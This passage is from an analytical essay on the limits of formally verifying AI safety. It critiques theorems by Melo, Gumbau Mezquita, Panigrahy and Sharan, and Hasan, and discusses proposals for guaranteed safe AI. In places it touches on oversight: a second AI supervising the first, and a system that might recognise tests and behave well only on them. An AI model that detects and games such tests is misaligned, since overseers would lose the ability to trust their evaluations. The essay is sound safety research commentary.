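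The proof assumes that the verifier must handle any model, and Melo and colleagues conclude that engineers should not attempt this. They propose starting with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. This gives infinitely many aligned models, though it leaves out many others. For example, an image classifier might be required to report the probability that a picture shows a cat. Its raw output could be any number, but if the last component replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1, the output is always between 0 and 1.

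They also want every system to halt, as an ordinary neural network does. If a system's input has L bits, one could in principle run the judge on all 2ᴸ cases, but this is impractical for all but very short inputs. They suggest "masking" the output instead. The system runs the judge on each answer before releasing it, and replaces any answer the judge rejects with a dummy answer the judge accepts. Masking doesn't require anyone to verify the network, but the network must always produce an answer for the judge to examine.

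An agent that repeatedly calls a halting model may still run forever. Melo and colleagues propose either adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps, or penalising it for running too long, with a penalty larger than any reward it could earn.

Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is true if the input has a fixed size, as in their network example, but not if inputs can be any length. The strange adding program always halts, yet no algorithm can determine for every M whether it adds correctly. Masking avoids this problem because the judge examines only one answer at a time. Melo and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

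One objection to all these theorems is that real computers have finite memory, so everything about them is decidable. Melo and colleagues answer that checking a finite computer takes a much bigger one, which needs a still bigger one to check it, and so on without end. They add that a limit on running time is useful only if it is tractable, and suggest 2⁸⁰ steps rather than 2^1,000,000. Even 2⁸⁰ steps would take almost four million years at ten billion steps a second.

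Their answer is right about methods that check every state, but a proof doesn't have to do that. Floyd's few-line proof about adding up a list covers lists of every length, and Isabelle checked the seL4 proof without visiting each of the kernel's states.

### All finite systems at once

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that halting and finite memory don't solve the problem. He accepts that any question about one particular finite system is decidable. But an AI that modifies itself might turn into a different finite system, so he wants a guarantee that covers all of them, and he proves that no algorithm can provide one in general.

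The proof uses a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. It concerns first-order logic, in which we can make statements about objects and the relations between them using words such as "and", "not", "all" and "some". For any Turing machine M, we can write a statement that describes a complete run of M: the symbol in each square of the tape at each moment, the machine's state and position, and a final moment at which it halts. Some finite collection of objects fits this description if and only if M halts, so the statement's negation is true of every finite collection if and only if M never halts. An algorithm that could list all the statements true of every finite collection would therefore eventually identify every machine that never halts. Running the machines would identify those that do halt, so the two methods together would solve the halting problem.

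The argument assumes that the systems have no upper limit on their size. If an AI's memory has a fixed limit, however large, there are only finitely many systems it could become, and the question is decidable. So the argument doesn't rule out Melo and colleagues' proposal when inputs and memory are limited in size. Gumbau Mezquita's other objection, which is harder to avoid, is that verifying even a single finite system can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case, so a verifier may never finish in practice.

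### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also asks whether a safety guarantee can survive self-modification. He models self-modification as a rule that turns every program into a successor, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor have the same status, safe or unsafe. He assumes that programs computing the same function have successors that compute the same function. He also assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never answers is unsafe and has an unsafe successor.

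For example, suppose "safe" means that a program answers every input, and the rule changes a program so that it keeps its answer to the input 0 but loops forever on all other inputs. A program that repeats its input is safe, but its successor isn't. In general, under these assumptions, whether a program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe depends only on what the program computes. This match holds for some programs and not for others, so the question is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

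Yudkowsky wanted a system to modify itself only when it has a proof that the change is safe. If the system's proof checker stays correct, this rule never makes a safe program unsafe, so the theorem doesn't apply. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that allowing only certain kinds of modification avoids his theorem but prevents some self-improvement. Requiring proofs also prevents some improvements, because the system must reject good changes whose proofs are too long to find.

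He rejects having a second AI supervise the first, because a weaker supervisor will miss some violations and somebody would have to verify an equally powerful one too. This argument assumes that the supervisor has to understand everything the AI might do. But Cedar's policies and the proof checker Keel are far simpler than the programs whose requests or proofs they check, and people have proved properties of both.

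Another theorem concerns verifiers that test a system on a finite set of inputs and approve it if it behaves well on all of them. For any such set, some system behaves well on those inputs and badly on every other. This is a fair warning about testing, especially of a system that might recognise the tests. Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to every practical verifier, arguing that no algorithm can examine infinitely many inputs, but a proof like Floyd's covers every input without running the program on any of them.

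### A question that only others can answer

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, under strict definitions of these terms. An AI is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. The 2026 conference version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". The new terms fit better, since an AI that answers "don't know" to everything would count as safe under the old ones.

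Their main example is the task of deciding whether a program always stops. For any AI, called A, consider this program:

```
G:
    ask A whether G always stops
    if A answers "yes":
        loop for ever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If A answers "yes", G runs forever and A has made a false claim. So if A is accurate, it never answers "yes", and G stops. People who trust A can conclude from this argument that G stops, but A can't give that answer.

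This version assumes that A always finishes, because otherwise G could wait forever. The full proof avoids the assumption by having G check a written record instead of running A. G now receives a program P and a supposed record of every step A took when asked about P. G checks each step against A's rules, which takes a finite time. If the record is genuine and ends with "yes", G runs P on P's own text and the record, and returns the result with the word "Not" in front. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, P stops whenever a genuine record ends with "yes", so G always stops. But suppose there were a genuine record of A answering "yes" about G. Given its own text and this record, G would have to return its own result with "Not" in front, which is impossible. So A never answers "yes" about G.

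Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning problems and to whether a program ever enters a harmful state. They also consider an AI that only has to estimate probabilities to within 0.25. If the AI always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with at least 99% probability, but for which the AI must output "don't know".

The people in these proofs succeed because they are allowed to assume that A is accurate. A can work out that G stops if A is accurate, but it can't answer "yes" without assuming its own accuracy. If A's makers add that assumption, they get a new AI, and there is a new version of G that the new AI can't judge. People can be in the same position. Suppose somebody asks Alice, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Neither "yes" nor "no" is a correct answer for her, but Bob can predict what she will do. A second AI could likewise judge G. The theorem therefore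 doesn't show that people reason better than machines. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that it does, and they distinguish their result from the arguments of J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who thought that Gödel's theorem puts people ahead of every machine.

Writing A in a restricted language doesn't avoid the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a version with a time limit. A certain program won't stop within T steps, and there is a short proof of this, but A can't establish it if A may run for only slightly fewer than T steps. Asking A only about programs in a weaker language than its own does help, because G has to contain A, or at least A's rules, and a weaker language may be unable to express them. For example, a checker written in System T can run any LOOP program to the end, and no LOOP program can reproduce the checker to contradict it.

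### A theorem about complexity

The theorems discussed so far concern programs, but *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) considers single decisions. It encodes an input, the AI's output and a policy as one string of bits, x. The string complies if the output satisfies the policy. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a string of a million zeros has much lower complexity than a random string of the same length.

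Hasan proves that, for any sound set of axioms, once n is large enough, no proof can establish both that a decision complies and that its Kolmogorov complexity is greater than n. Chaitin's original argument uses a short program that searches for a proof of the second statement. Hasan's argument is the same, except that the program searches for a proof of both. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant decision whose complexity exceeds some bound.

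This conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the policy is that the output must be an exact copy of the input, and the input is a million random bits. A verifier can compare the two copies bit by bit and prove that the output complies. It can't prove that the bits have high complexity, but it doesn't need to, because compliance doesn't depend on that. Whenever a simple calculation can determine whether a decision complies, a verifier can certify every compliant decision, however complex. The result doesn't depend on whether the AI is universal, so a restricted language wouldn't change it.

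Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each decision. This is a reasonable idea, but it wouldn't get around his theorem if his conclusion were right. Under his definitions, a verifier can certify a decision if some proof of compliance exists, so a decision the verifier couldn't certify would have no proof to attach.

### Building systems together with their proofs

None of these theorems prevents people from building only what they can prove safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed doing this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They want computer hardware that runs an AI program only if the program comes with a proof that it meets certain requirements, such as never escaping or designing a biological weapon. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

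They imagine a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. Under their scheme, the design program would produce only what it could prove harmless. The data centre would run only certified programs, and the DNA machine and the drones would also require proofs, so the attack could fail at any stage.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides the task of guaranteeing safety into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may show only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

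A restricted language could make some of these proofs easier. But it would help only with the verifier, and the world model is probably the hardest of the three parts.

### The world outside the program

A proof about a physical system is only as reliable as the description of the world it assumes. Engineers at JPL used formal methods to check part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. They could prove that the design contained no errors of certain kinds, but not that the rover would land safely, or even that a transistor wouldn't fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If so, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

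Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a DNA machine keeps the risk of harmful uses below a conservative limit. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and a human body over months or years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell of about two billion atoms, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

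Self-driving cars have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Their sensors are noisy, the number of people nearby may be unknown, and nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Companies have spent heavily on safety and use formal methods to check parts of the software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Proving that a chatbot never misleads anyone would be even harder, because the proof would need a model of how readers think.

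Supporters of guaranteed safety can reply that a proof doesn't require an exact simulation, only a cautious limit that certainly holds, even if it forbids many harmless actions. For example, a machine that makes DNA could be restricted to an approved list of sequences. Proving that its program obeys the list would be easy, and the program could be written in almost any restricted language. However, the machine couldn't make anything new, and biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list and whether somebody could combine several of them into a dangerous one.

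Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that testing isn't enough when people, or the AI itself, are looking for gaps. This is a good reason to want proofs, but an adversary can look for gaps in the world model too. In an example from Hasan, vehicles from different makers share what their sensors detect and could attach a cryptographic proof to each message. Such a proof could establish that a car had processed its data according to the agreed rules, but it would still be valid if mud on the camera had hidden a cyclist.
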